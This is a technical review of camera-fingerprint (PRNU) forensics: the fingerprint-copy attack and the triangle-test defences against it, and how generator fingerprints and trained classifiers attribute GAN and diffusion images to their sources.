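*Beyond PRNU* presents a neural network that extracts a device-specific fingerprint other than PRNU. Analysts can look for this fingerprint too, and it might remain after an attacker removes the PRNU.

### Copying Alice's fingerprint

Goljan and colleagues explain the copying attack with two characters, Alice and Eve. Alice posts her photographs on the internet. Eve downloads $N$ of them, estimates the fingerprint of Alice's camera, and adds it to an incriminating picture $J$ from a different camera:

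$$J' = J\,(1+\alpha \hat K_E)$$

$\hat K_E$ is Eve's estimate of the fingerprint of Alice's camera, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The multiplication imitates real PRNU, so the forged picture $J'$ passes the test for Alice's camera. A stricter PCE threshold would not protect Alice, because Eve can choose $\alpha$ so that the forgery scores about as high as a genuine photograph.

The forgery still contains the fingerprint of the camera that actually took it. Kirchner considers copying generally harder than removal, since a convincing forgery should not contain this second fingerprint. Goljan and colleagues think Eve would probably do better to leave it in. The PCE test for Alice's camera doesn't detect other fingerprints, and an analyst can't look for the fingerprint of Eve's camera without a reference. They assume that Eve has never published a picture from her camera and destroys the camera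 afterwards. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Geradts, 2026) also covers the case where $J$ is AI-generated and there is no second camera.

Eve can still make mistakes. Her forgery may have JPEG settings that Alice's camera never uses, or traces of a different camera's colour interpolation. Fridrich adds that overexposed areas of a real photograph, such as a white sky, contain no PRNU, so a fingerprint there would look suspicious. Goljan and colleagues assume Eve avoids the compression and colour mistakes, and look for a defence that still works.

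### The triangle test

Their defence relies on Eve's estimate being imperfect. The residual of each of Alice's photographs, $W_I = IK + \Xi_I$, contains noise and remnants of the scene, $\Xi_I$, as well as the PRNU. When Eve averages $N$ such residuals, the PRNU is preserved, but a little of each photograph's $\Xi_I$ also remains, and she copies it into the forgery along with the fingerprint. The forgery therefore shares both the PRNU and traces of $\Xi_I$ with each photograph she used. *On the Information Leakage Quantification of Camera Fingerprint Estimates* (Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González, 2022) reached the same premise from a concern about privacy, finding that a fingerprint estimate leaks considerable information about the images used to make it.

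To detect the excess, Alice needs to know how similar the residuals of two pictures should be if they share only PRNU. She makes her own fingerprint estimate $\hat K_A$ from pictures that Eve cannot have used, and calculates

$$\hat c = \mathrm{corr}(W_I,\hat K_A)\times \mathrm{corr}(W_{J'},\hat K_A)\times \frac{\mu}{q^2}$$

The factor $\mu$ corrects for how the brightness of the two pictures varies from place to place, and $q$ corrects for errors in Alice's fingerprint. If both corrections are negligible and each picture has a correlation of 0.1 with her fingerprint, the pictures should have a correlation of about 0.01 with each other. If the actual correlation is 0.02, they must share something besides that fingerprint. The "triangle test" is named after the three correlations between the photograph, the suspect picture and Alice's fingerprint.

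The prediction is inexact, so Alice calibrates it on photographs that Eve did not use. When plotted against the predicted correlations, the actual correlations for these photographs lie close to a straight line. Alice uses the scatter around the line to estimate how large an excess can arise by chance, and sets her threshold accordingly.

The excess correlation shrinks as Eve uses more photographs. Fridrich shows that using a photograph in the forgery multiplies its expected correlation by $1+\alpha R/N$, where $N$ is the number of photographs used and $R$ depends mainly on how strong the photograph's other noise is compared with its PRNU. If the correlation is 50% too high with 20 photographs, it will be 10% too high with 100, provided the other quantities stay the same.

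Goljan and colleagues tested this by adding the fingerprint of a Canon G2 to six pictures from a Canon A520. The typical change was less than one brightness step. For calibration they had 669 other G2 photographs that were not used in the forgery. Fridrich later reported a similar experiment with the same cameras, including a run with 200 photographs. The table shows the share of the photographs Eve used that the test identified at a false alarm rate of 0.001. Each range covers the six forged pictures.

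| Photographs Eve used | Goljan and colleagues | Fridrich |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 100% for all six | 95–100% |
| 50 | 60–100% | 64–94% |
| 100 | 20–76% | 21–63% |
| 200 | not tested | 3–15% |

Even the lower detection rates are useful to Alice, because they apply to each photograph separately. If Eve used 100 photographs and the test identifies 20% of them, Alice has about 20 hits. The test would produce only 0.1 hits on average from 100 photographs that Eve had not used. If errors on different photographs are independent, as Goljan and colleagues assume, 20 hits leave little doubt that the picture is a forgery.

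Alice can make better use of the evidence by pooling it, testing whether the combined deviations of many photographs are too large to be chance. In the sample case, Eve had used 100 of 200 candidate photographs. Testing each photograph individually identified about 48% of those she had used. When Goljan and colleagues pooled 40 candidates drawn at random, about half of which Eve had used, they detected the forgery about 99% of the time. At a stricter false alarm rate of 0.0001, individual tests identified about 11% of the photographs Eve had used, while the pooled test detected the forgery about 82% of the time. The pooled test doesn't show which photographs Eve used, but Alice doesn't need to know that to clear her name.

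### What Alice needs

Alice needs the suspect picture and her camera, or at least enough photographs from it to which Eve could not have had access. Her fingerprint estimate doesn't have to be very good, since Goljan and colleagues got almost the same results with 15 evenly lit pictures as with 100. The calibration takes more photographs, although they expect far fewer than 669 would often be enough.

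Most importantly, Alice needs copies of at least some of the photographs Eve used. She doesn't have to know which ones they are, but Kirchner points out that she may have to check every picture she has ever made public. If Eve borrowed the camera, took her own enrolment pictures and deleted them, Alice has no copies to test.

Alice may still detect the forgeries if Eve makes two of them with the same fingerprint estimate. Both then contain the same estimation errors, so Alice can run the triangle test on one against the other. At a false alarm rate of 0.001, this detected 82% to 99% of forgeries when Eve had used 20 photographs, and 40% to 85% when she had used 100. Detection falls more slowly than in the ordinary test as Eve uses more photographs, because the two forgeries share the errors from all her photographs rather than the small contribution from one.

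### When Eve has a thousand photographs

Many people have more than a hundred pictures online. Barni, Santoyo García and Tondi (2018), in *An Improved Statistic for the Pooled Triangle Test against PRNU-Copy Attack*, found a weakness in the original pooled test. It essentially adds up squared deviations, so a correlation that is too low counts as evidence of forgery just as much as one that is too high. Copying should only make correlations too high. They therefore kept the sign of each deviation $d_i$, measured in standard deviations:

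$$V = \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(d_i)\,d_i^2$$

This makes a great difference when there are many small deviations. Suppose Eve used all 1,000 candidate photographs, and the correlations average only 0.1 standard deviations too high. The sum of squares rises by 10, which is too small to detect against a random spread of about 45, while the signed sum rises by about 160 against a spread of about 55.

In the experiment, Eve used 1,000 photographs from a Nikon D7000 to forge 1,024-by-1,024-pixel pictures, a difficult case because small pictures contain less evidence. The new test detected 95% of the forgeries and the old one less than 8%. The false alarm rate was 3%, so about one in 33 genuine photographs from Alice's camera would be flagged as a forgery. This error also matters in court, because it would let a guilty owner disown a real photograph.

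Eve can also try to keep the telltale remnants of Alice's pictures out of her estimate of the fingerprint. *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (2019) mentions several variants of the attack that the triangle test is reportedly less likely to expose. Barni and colleagues reply that these methods were designed to defeat the test on individual photographs and lose most of their effect against the pooled version.

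Alice doesn't need the triangle test if the forgery is supposed to be an uncompressed original but Eve had only compressed photographs to work from. Compression destroys the finest detail of the fingerprint, so Eve's estimate lacks it, and Alice can check whether it is missing. When Kirchner wrote in 2022, Eve had no known practical way to recover this detail from photographs with moderately strong compression.

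In the newest test of the copying attack, Geradts simulated 100 pairs of cameras and used 10 pictures from one camera in each pair to forge its fingerprint onto a picture from the other. Every forgery reached a PCE of 60, and a version of the triangle test separated forgeries from innocent pictures with an AUROC of 0.999. That figure is less informative than it seems. Using only 10 source pictures favoured the triangle test, and the innocent pictures came from the second camera, so they did not match the first one anyway. An examiner would use the triangle test on pictures that do match, and needs to know how often it wrongly flags genuine ones. Genuine pictures share PRNU with all the source pictures, which raises the correlations in Geradts's score, so they might well score high too.

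The experiment does show the danger of a fixed threshold. A cut-off of three standard deviations flagged 13% of innocent pictures, when it would have flagged about 0.1% if their scores had followed a Gaussian distribution. Geradts advises examiners to set the threshold using real pictures from matching devices, and warns that the simulated thresholds don't carry over to casework.

Geradts regards neural networks that transfer fingerprints as the main open problem. One of them, SpoC, adds the traces of a chosen camera model to a picture without explicitly estimating and adding a fingerprint. This weakens the statistical link to particular photographs that the triangle test needs. Detectors based on neural networks might catch such forgeries, but their decisions are hard to explain to a court.

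### What a missing match can mean

A forger has to make a picture match a particular camera. That camera's owner has good reason to build a fresh fingerprint, collect the photographs that Eve could have downloaded and test them, and is able to do so. Successful removal leaves a picture that matches no camera on file, which also happens when the right camera was never enrolled, the picture is too dark, or the analyst can't find the right alignment.

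Innocent editing can also remove the fingerprint. Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026), in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, warn that a denoising program could do this, although Fridrich's Olympus example shows that mild denoising does not always do so. They advise examiners to finish the other technical analyses before enhancing a picture.

The possibility of removal also makes a missing match much weaker evidence that a suspect's camera did not take the picture. In the Flickr test, the method missed 2.4% of true matches. Without tampering, a missing match would therefore be about 40 times as likely if another camera took the picture as if the suspect's did. If half of the people in the suspect's position would successfully remove the fingerprint, the method would miss about 51% of true matches, and a missing match would be only about twice as likely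 if another camera took the picture.

An analyst may find signs of processing, such as lost resolution or unnatural smoothness, just as some watermark-removal tools leave traces. These signs can show that someone altered the picture, but they don't identify the camera. The person who could most easily provide the camera for comparison is often the one who removed the fingerprint.

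## The camera method applied to image generators

An image generator has no sensor, so its pictures contain no PRNU. In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) tried the camera method on generated images anyway. They reasoned that a generator passes every image through the same long series of filters, which might leave their own mark. According to the review *Synthetic Image Verification in the Era of Generative AI* (2024), much of the early research on attributing synthetic images also adapted methods that had worked elsewhere in forensics.

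The generators in the study were generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading type at the time. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ (or, in some versions, an existing picture) into an image, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. Mahara and Rishe (2025), in *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images*, give the standard objective:

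$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to rate real images close to 1 and generated ones close to 0, and adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. This removes flaws that the discriminator detects, but a faint pattern that it misses can remain.

### The 2018 experiments

Marra and colleagues followed the camera procedure closely. They subtracted a denoised copy from each image and assumed that the residual was the sum of a fixed pattern $P$ and random noise:

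$$W_i = P + \Xi_i, \qquad \hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i$$

They then correlated the residuals of new images with the estimate $\hat P$.

The first experiment used a CycleGAN that turned pictures of oranges into pictures of apples and a Progressive GAN (ProGAN) that made pictures of kitchens. For each GAN, the average of only a few residuals consisted mostly of remnants of the pictured scenes. Averaging 512 residuals, which reduces random noise by a factor of about 23, produced a stable, nearly periodic pattern. A camera needs far fewer enrolment pictures because the analyst can photograph a plain subject such as a cloudy sky. A generator that only makes kitchens can't produce such plain pictures, so the analyst has to average many residuals to remove the traces of the scenes.

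New images correlated clearly with their own generator's fingerprint, while their correlations with the other generator's fingerprint were scattered around zero. The AUROC for separating the two groups of correlations was 0.990 for the CycleGAN images and 0.998 for the ProGAN images. Marra and colleagues also estimated the energy each pattern would have in an average of infinitely many residuals. The CycleGAN pattern had about four times the energy of the ProGAN pattern (0.0377 against 0.0088) but a slightly lower AUROC. This is possible because normalised correlation depends on the pattern's strength relative to the rest of the residual.

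The second experiment had 22 sources: nine CycleGANs, six ProGANs, five versions of a face-editing GAN called StarGAN, and two Nikon cameras for comparison. Each source contributed 1,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels, 512 for estimating its fingerprint and 488 for testing. Marra and colleagues assigned each test image to the source with the closest fingerprint and got 90.3% right, compared with 4.5% expected from random guessing.

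Attribution was almost perfect for most of the GANs. The main exceptions were two StarGAN sources, one that made faces look male and one that made them smile. But the five StarGAN sources are a single network with five settings, so confusing them is hardly an error if the aim is to identify the generator. The cameras did slightly worse than most of the GANs, which Marra and colleagues attribute to the cameras' weaker patterns. The small image size probably also hurt the cameras' results, since a 256 by 256 picture has less than a hundredth of the pixels of a twelve-megapixel photograph.

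The 90.3% is a closed-set result, and it may partly reflect differences in subject, because most of the GANs had their own, such as bedrooms, churches or zebras. Denoising leaves some edges and texture in the residual, and if most pictures of churches have similar edges in similar places, some of these will survive the averaging. The experiment can't show how much of the difference between the church and bedroom fingerprints comes from the generator and how much from the subject.

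Marra and colleagues repeated the test after compressing all the generated images as JPEGs at quality 95, and accuracy hardly changed, at 90.1%. Quality 95 is very light compression, and the enrolment images apparently went through it too. A picture that an investigator gets from a social network has usually been compressed more heavily, and by an unknown amount.

They also used fingerprints in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in the summer of 2018, where the task was to separate real from GAN-generated pictures in a collection of 1,000. Their main tool was a neural network, but the fingerprints revealed a large group of 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images from the same GAN. Combining the two methods gave an AUROC of 0.999. They don't report what the network scored alone, so it is unknown how much the fingerprints contributed.

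### How upsampling leaves a pattern

A generator typically starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in steps until it reaches the size of the final image. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) explain in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* why the layers that do this, called upsampling layers, leave periodic traces. The two most common kinds are both equivalent to inserting a zero after each value and then applying a filter to fill the gaps.

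Inserting zeros into a row of equal values, 100, 100, 100, gives 100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 0. If the filter fills each gap with half of the left neighbour plus half of the right one, the row becomes flat again. If the network has learned weights of 0.49 instead of 0.5, the row becomes 100, 98, 100, 98, and every image from this network will tend to have the same faint alternation, which looks like a checkerboard in two dimensions.

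The same thing can be seen in the frequencies. Let $x$ be a row of $N$ values and $X(k)$ the strength of its $k$-th frequency. After the zeros go in, the row has $2N$ values, and because the zeros contribute nothing to the sum,

$$X'(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-i2\pi k(2n)/(2N)} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-i2\pi kn/N} = X(k \bmod N)$$

The lower half of the new spectrum is therefore the old spectrum, and the upper half is a second copy of it. This copy consists of rapid pixel-to-pixel changes that were not in the original, and the filter has to remove them. In transposed convolution, the network learns the filter during training and may not learn to remove them well. Nearest-neighbour upsampling has a fixed smoothing filter that does better but still leaves some of the copy. Stronger smoothing would blur the picture.

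In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) compared several upsampling methods and found weaker artefacts with the more elaborate ones and with larger filters. They list CycleGAN among the networks that use transposed convolution and ProGAN among those that use the simpler fixed methods. This fits the 2018 study, in which CycleGAN had the stronger pattern, although two networks are not much evidence.

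Zhang and colleagues also showed that the architecture alone can produce useful traces. They trained a network with CycleGAN's design to reproduce real photographs, then trained a detector to distinguish the spectra of the copies from those of the originals, without using any images from an actual CycleGAN. When the photographs were of horses, the detector correctly classified an average of 94.0% of real and CycleGAN images across 14 subjects, slightly more than a detector trained on actual CycleGAN images of horses (92.9%). When the photographs were of winter landscapes, it classified only 72.4% correctly, compared with 92.1% for a detector trained on actual CycleGAN images of winter landscapes.

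Sinitsa and Fried (2023), in *Deep Image Fingerprint*, trained a network to output a single plain grey image, and it could not do so perfectly. A version with only upsampling layers left a periodic pattern, while one with only ordinary convolution layers left lines, which Sinitsa and Fried trace to the way these layers pad the image at its borders. A network's layers can thus cause a pattern even when the training data contains no scene and no variety.

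### Closer to a camera model than to a camera

Marra and colleagues compare their fingerprints to PRNU, but they suggest that a long series of filters causes them, which is more like the processing that produces non-unique artefacts in cameras.

| | Camera PRNU | Generator pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Random flaws in the silicon and in pixel size | The network's layers and weights, and sometimes its training images |
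| Sources with the same pattern | One sensor | Every copy of the model |
| Shape | Random over the whole sensor | Often nearly periodic |
| Usual model | Multiplies the light | Adds to the image |
| Who can collect enrolment images | Anyone with the camera or its pictures | Anyone who can run the model or has its images |

The standard clean-up step in camera analysis flattens spikes in the spectrum. It would remove much of what Marra and colleagues found, because those spikes are a large part of the evidence linking an image to its generator.

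The standard camera score, peak-to-correlation energy (PCE), would not work well either. PCE divides the squared correlation at the peak by the average squared correlation over other shifts. If a pattern repeats exactly every four pixels in both directions, it matches itself equally well at one in every 16 shifts. That average is then at least about a sixteenth of the peak, so the PCE can't go above about 16, however strong the pattern is. The usual threshold is 60. The GAN patterns were only approximately periodic, so this limit would not strictly apply to them, but it shows why plain correlation was the more suitable score.

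Because the pattern repeats, an analyst has to try only 16 alignments instead of millions if someone crops the picture. But repetition also means that the pattern contains little information. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels has 64 values per colour channel, compared with millions for PRNU, and generators with similar layers are likely to have similar patterns.

In the 2018 results, residuals from one GAN showed a weak correlation with the fingerprints of other GANs of the same architecture. Using a sample of known sources to represent unseen ones, as camera analysts do, is therefore much riskier with generators, because developers reuse each other's designs and weights.

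Forging a fingerprint is also easier with a generator than with a camera. Anyone who can run the generator can make as many enrolment images as they like, average them and then delete them, which defeats the triangle test as borrowing Alice's camera would.

The additive model is the weakest part of the analogy. Marra and colleagues chose it because they had no statistical model of how a GAN marks its images. In the upsampling example above, the values alternated between 100 and 98, but a row of 50s would alternate between 50 and 49. The trace from that one step is proportional to the signal, much as PRNU is proportional to the light. Later layers transform the trace in complicated ways, so neither an additive nor a multiplicative model is likely to be exact. Plain averaging can still recover the part of the pattern that stays the same from image to image.

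*Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (2026) offers evidence that different generators' fingerprints add up without interfering. Subtracting one generator's spectrum from another's left both ProGAN's stripes and the spots of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion clearly visible. However, both patterns will stay visible whenever the two spectra have peaks in different places, and the subtraction doesn't test whether a generator's pattern is independent of the scene.

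### Diffusion models

Most image generators since GANs are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. Corvi and Cozzolino, of the Naples group, and their colleagues applied the 2018 procedure to ten generators, five of them diffusion models, in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022). They averaged 1,000 residuals from each generator. Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion and GLIDE had strong spectral peaks, as the GANs did, but the peaks of ADM and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 were much weaker. Evidently, not all generators leave a strong periodic pattern in the way that all cameras leave PRNU.

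Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which removes noise from a small compressed version of the picture and then uses a decoder to enlarge the result to full size. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues compared three such models in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023). Two had decoders that enlarged the picture by a factor of four, and their residuals had a pattern that repeated every four pixels. The third had a decoder that enlarged it by a factor of eight, and its spectral peaks lay at multiples of one eighth.

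*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) measured the decoder's share of the trace in photographs partly replaced by a latent diffusion model. The unreplaced background also passes through the encoder, which compresses it, and then the decoder. This round trip alone accounted for 97.3% of the change in the background's spectrum, and the diffusion process added 1.6%.

Some of the pattern can come from the training images. Corvi and colleagues studied two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs saved as JPEGs at quality 75. The generated bedrooms contained the eight-by-eight grid that JPEG compression leaves, although they had never been compressed. Models of the same two designs did not produce the grid when trained on ImageNet, where it is barely visible. A fingerprint taken from one of the bedroom models would therefore partly match ordinary compressed photographs.

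Routine processing can hide the pattern a generator leaves in its images. Corvi and colleagues blurred, sharpened, resized and compressed images from Stable Diffusion, and in most cases they could hardly recognise the original pattern. With strong JPEG compression, the compression grid covered it completely.

*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2018 method on newer generators, using eight images at a time to separate 25 unfamiliar models from 12 enrolled ones. The AUROC was 0.79 on untouched 512-pixel crops and 0.71 after JPEG compression at quality 85. Many of the unfamiliar models were related to an enrolled one. For the eight unrelated models, the AUROC on untouched crops was 0.87.

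### Retraining and fine-tuning

The nearest equivalent to two cameras of the same model is one generator design trained twice from different random starting values. Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) argue in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* that separately trained GANs have distinct fingerprints, and the classifier they trained could tell apart images from GANs that differed only in those starting values.

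In *Deepfake Network Architecture Attribution*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for traces of a generator that stay the same across an image. They divided generated faces into 16 squares, trained classifiers on squares from one position, and tested them on all 16. One classifier distinguished four GAN architectures, all trained on the same collection of celebrity faces, with above 90% accuracy at every position. Another, which had to distinguish four ProGANs that differed only in their random starting values, did well at the position it was trained on but much worse elsewhere.

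The architecture therefore seems to leave a trace across the whole picture, as expected of layers that treat all positions alike. The traces left by the weights vary from place to place, and Yang and colleagues suggest that they may be connected with content such as eyes or a mouth. The camera method adds up evidence over the whole picture, so it is better suited to the architecture's trace. Using one set of faces for all the architectures also avoids the problem in the 2018 study, where the subject varied along with the generator.

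A shared architecture appears to matter less for current text-to-image models. Chen and colleagues studied Playground v2, which was trained from scratch but has the same architecture and decoder as SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. Its fingerprint was about as far from the SDXL family's (6.85 on their scale) as from those of two older Stable Diffusion families (7.02 and 6.46). Models within one family were 3.30 apart on average. The study's method averages features from a neural network instead of noise residuals, so it may pick up differences in style or brightness that the camera procedure would mostly subtract.

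Fine-tuning a large generator, which means continuing its training on new images, is far more common than training one from scratch. Chen and colleagues tested whether sets of 16 images from modified models could still be traced to the original model. They succeeded in 551 of 576 cases with eight close relatives in the Stable Diffusion families, including lightly modified, compressed and merged models, but in only one of 360 cases with five models heavily fine-tuned toward a style such as anime or photorealism.

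However, the amount a model has been changed only roughly predicts whether its images can be traced to the original model. In the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 family, images from one faster version were traced to the original in 1% of cases, while images from another fast version were traced to it in 99%.

Changing the decoder can mislead the method. When Chen and colleagues decoded compressed pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the decoder of version 2.1, the method matched all 24 sets to version 2.1. But SDXL and two newer models kept their attribution in at least 19 of 24 sets after their pictures passed through another family's encoder and decoder. This may be because Chen and colleagues shrank every picture to 256 pixels before analysing it. Shrinking a 1,024-pixel picture, such as those from SDXL, removes most of its fine periodic detail, so the match must depend on something else.

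Marra and colleagues had raised several of these issues at the end of their paper, asking how the fingerprint depends on the layers and weights and whether fine-tuning would change it. They also pointed out that the answers could help an attacker "find ways to remove the fingerprint from generated images", but left that question open. They tried only one alteration, light JPEG compression.

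## Trained classifiers for a known list of generators

Marra and colleagues averaged residuals, which recovers whatever one generator's images have in common, including anything other generators share. In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, Yu, Davis and Fritz instead trained a neural network to identify the source of an image, so that it would learn the differences between sources. The GANs they tested are now outdated and produced images of only 128 by 128 pixels, but most closed-set methods are still classifiers of this kind.

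### Learning two fingerprints together

The network converts an image into 512 numbers, which Yu and colleagues call the image fingerprint. It also stores 512 numbers for each source on the list, the model fingerprint. To score a source, it multiplies the two sets number by number and adds up the products. A standard formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y\mid I)=\frac{e^{f(I)\cdot w_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(I)\cdot w_{y'}}}$$

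Here $f(I)$ is the image fingerprint, $w_y$ is the model fingerprint of source $y$, and the sum runs over every source on the list. If fingerprints had three numbers instead of 512, an image fingerprint of (3, 1, 0) would score 6 against a model fingerprint of (2, 0, 1) and 3 against one of (0, 3, 1). If those two models were the only sources, their probabilities would be 95% and 5%.

Both kinds of fingerprint start out random. For each training image, the training procedure adjusts them to make the true source more probable and the others less so. Unlike a camera's fingerprint, which depends only on that camera's pictures, a model fingerprint learned this way also depends on which other sources are on the list. A pattern that all the sources share doesn't help tell them apart, so training doesn't reinforce it.

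The first test used images from five sources: real photographs and four GANs of different designs, all trained on the same photographs. Yu and colleagues used 100,000 images from each source for training and 10,000 for testing. The network identified the correct source for 99.43% of face images and 98.58% of bedroom images, compared with 20% for random guessing. The camera-style method of Marra and colleagues scored 86.61% and 67.84% on the same task.

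### A trained network in place of the denoiser

It is hard to tell what 512 abstract numbers represent, so Yu and colleagues built a second version in which both fingerprints are pictures. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. If $R(I)$ is the reconstruction, the image fingerprint is

$$F_I = R(I) - I$$

Apart from its sign, this is the noise residual used in camera analysis, computed by a trained network instead of a hand-made filter. The model fingerprint is an image of the same size, but its pixel values are learned directly in training rather than calculated by averaging residuals. The score is the normalised correlation between the two, as with cameras.

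Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$20\,L_{\text{pix}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

$L_{\text{pix}}$ is the total difference between the reconstruction and the original, so it keeps the residual small. $L_{\text{adv}}$ comes from a discriminator like the one in a GAN and keeps the reconstruction realistic. $L_{\text{cls}}$ is low when the residual matches the right model fingerprint better than the others. The autoencoder therefore learns to leave the features that distinguish the listed sources in the residual. In a test with eleven sources, this version correctly identified the source of 97.07% of face images and 96.58% of bedroom images, slightly less than the main network's 99.14% and 97.04%.

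A trained classifier may separate sources by something other than noise, however. The learned fingerprint for real faces concentrated on the eyes, which have nothing to do with PRNU, while those for generated faces also used the background. The camera method is designed to exclude the scene from the start, but training a network to identify the source doesn't force it to do the same.

### One different training image

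The eleven sources in that test were real photographs and ten ProGANs that differed only in their random seeds, the starting values for training. In another test, Yu and colleagues kept the seed fixed and varied the training photographs. They trained each ProGAN on a set of 100,000, which differed from a base set by anywhere from one photograph to all of them. The network still identified the right source for 99.50% of face images and 97.66% of bedroom images.

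A single different photograph is enough because it slightly changes one training step, which changes every later step and therefore the final weights. As a check, Yu and colleagues trained two ProGANs on the same data with the same seed, and the network could not tell them apart.

In these tests, each training run produced a model with its own fingerprint, much as each camera sensor has its own PRNU. This could help a company that suspects a competitor of copying its model, since an independently trained model would have a different fingerprint even if the training data were the same. However, an analyst may need new enrolment images whenever a developer retrains a model.

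The fingerprint also extended beyond fine detail. On face images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a version of the network trained for that size still distinguished the ten ProGANs and the real photographs with 95.50% accuracy. At 8 by 8 pixels, accuracy was 67.44%, compared with 9% for guessing. Little pixel-level noise survives that much shrinking, so the network must also have used broad differences in colour or layout.

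### Blur, noise, cropping and compression

Yu and colleagues then altered the test images of faces from the same eleven sources. They added noise (typically 2 to 4.5 brightness steps), blurred the images, cropped and enlarged them, compressed them at JPEG qualities between 10 and 75, or changed the lighting. Afterwards they retrained the network on images altered in the same way.

| Alteration | Camera-style method | Network before retraining | Network after retraining |
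| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 57.9% | 9.1% | 93.0% |
| Blur | 27.4% | 49.6% | 97.2% |
| Cropping | 9.8% | 46.8% | 98.3% |
| JPEG compression | 26.2% | 8.8% | 88.0% |
| New lighting | 86.6% | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| Random combination | 19.9% | 19.3% | 72.6% |

Before retraining, noise and compression reduced the network's accuracy to chance. The simpler camera-style method was much more accurate under both, although it had been less accurate on untouched images. After retraining, the network did better than the camera-style method, which improved much less, reaching 63.8% accuracy under noise and 44.6% under compression.

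Yu and colleagues call these alterations attacks, but the alterations are not tailored to the detector, as a white-box attack is. For the retraining, the researchers also assumed that the analyst knew which kind of alteration to expect.

### Two methods from 2025

Song and Itti (2025), in *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models*, look for the ways in which a generated image departs from real ones. They treat real images as points on a curved surface in the space of all possible images. The trace in a generated image $x$ is

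$$a = x - x^*$$

where $x^*$ is an estimate of the corresponding point on the surface. This has the same form as a noise residual, with $x^*$ in place of the denoised copy.

To find $x^*$, Song and Itti first train an autoencoder on the real images. They look up the real images whose compressed codes are closest to that of $x$ and take a kind of average of them. A plain average could fall off the surface, just as the midpoint between two points on a circle lies inside the circle. They therefore measure distances along the surface. For a small step $dz$ in the code, the squared length is

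$$\lVert J_\mu\,dz\rVert^2+\lVert J_\sigma\,dz\rVert^2$$

The two terms measure how much the step changes the decoded picture and the decoder's estimate of its uncertainty. The point $x^*$ is the closest overall, by this measure, to the neighbouring real images. A standard image classifier, ResNet-50, then learns to identify the generator from $a$.

Song and Itti tested 27 generator designs on four datasets. Each dataset covered 8 to 17 older generators, such as StyleGAN2 and early diffusion models, and Song and Itti added text-to-image models, including DALL-E 3 and Flux.1-dev. Accuracy was 78.2% for small pictures of objects and animals, and 74.7%, 65.8% and 67.1% for three sets of faces. Measuring distance along the surface instead of in a straight line raised accuracy by six percentage points on the objects and animals, but by only one or two on the faces.

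In the same comparison, Yu and colleagues' classifier scored only about 61% on each dataset, although it had scored 99% on eleven sources that included ten nearly identical ProGANs. Longer lists can't fully explain the drop, because the shortest list here had only eight older generators. Differences in training or image preparation probably matter too. Song and Itti's method also needs the generators' real training images, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

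*PRISM* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler signal. The researchers convert each colour channel into its component frequencies and divide the spectrum into 64 rings, from coarse to fine detail. For each ring they record the average strength of the frequencies and one value for their phase, which describes how the waves are shifted. This gives 64 × 2 × 3 = 384 numbers per image, whatever its size. They then apply linear discriminant analysis, a classical technique that finds the weighted sums of these numbers that best separate the sources relative to the spread within each source.

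The main test used six generators, which were Stable Diffusion 1.4, PixArt-α, SANA, VQGAN-CLIP, FuseDream and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the only closed model. All six received the same 40 prompts, and Ricco and colleagues tested on prompts left out of the training set. Over 1,000 random divisions of the prompts, the average accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 17% for guessing. Leaving out the phase lowered the average accuracy by about three percentage points.

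On four datasets from other researchers, accuracy ranged from 76.3% to 88.5%. The best result came from the dataset with the most sources, eight, and the two worst came from datasets with four and five. Ricco and colleagues mainly blame lossy compression, mixed image sizes and differences in colour encoding for the poor results. Image quality and preparation can evidently matter more than the number of sources.

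### Current commercial generators

In *ImageAttributionBench*, Mou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected images from 31 generators. Fourteen were commercial, including GPT-Image-1.5, Gemini-3-Pro-Image, Midjourney 6.0 and Grok 3's image model. They trained 13 attribution methods on images from this list. On unaltered images, the methods averaged 90.4% accuracy and the best reached 97.5%, compared with about 3% for random guessing. Blurring, shrinking or compressing the test images lowered the average to 47.3%, although one method still reached 90.0%.

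Livne and colleagues reached 95.0% accuracy on 27 open and commercial generators, including DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 3, using images from the internet with varied prompts and unknown settings. Their network cuts an image into 64-by-64-pixel squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores. With only 75 training images per generator, it was right 98.6% of the time on twenty generators, compared with 51.7% for a network trained on whole images. Each square contains little of the scene, and each image provides many squares.

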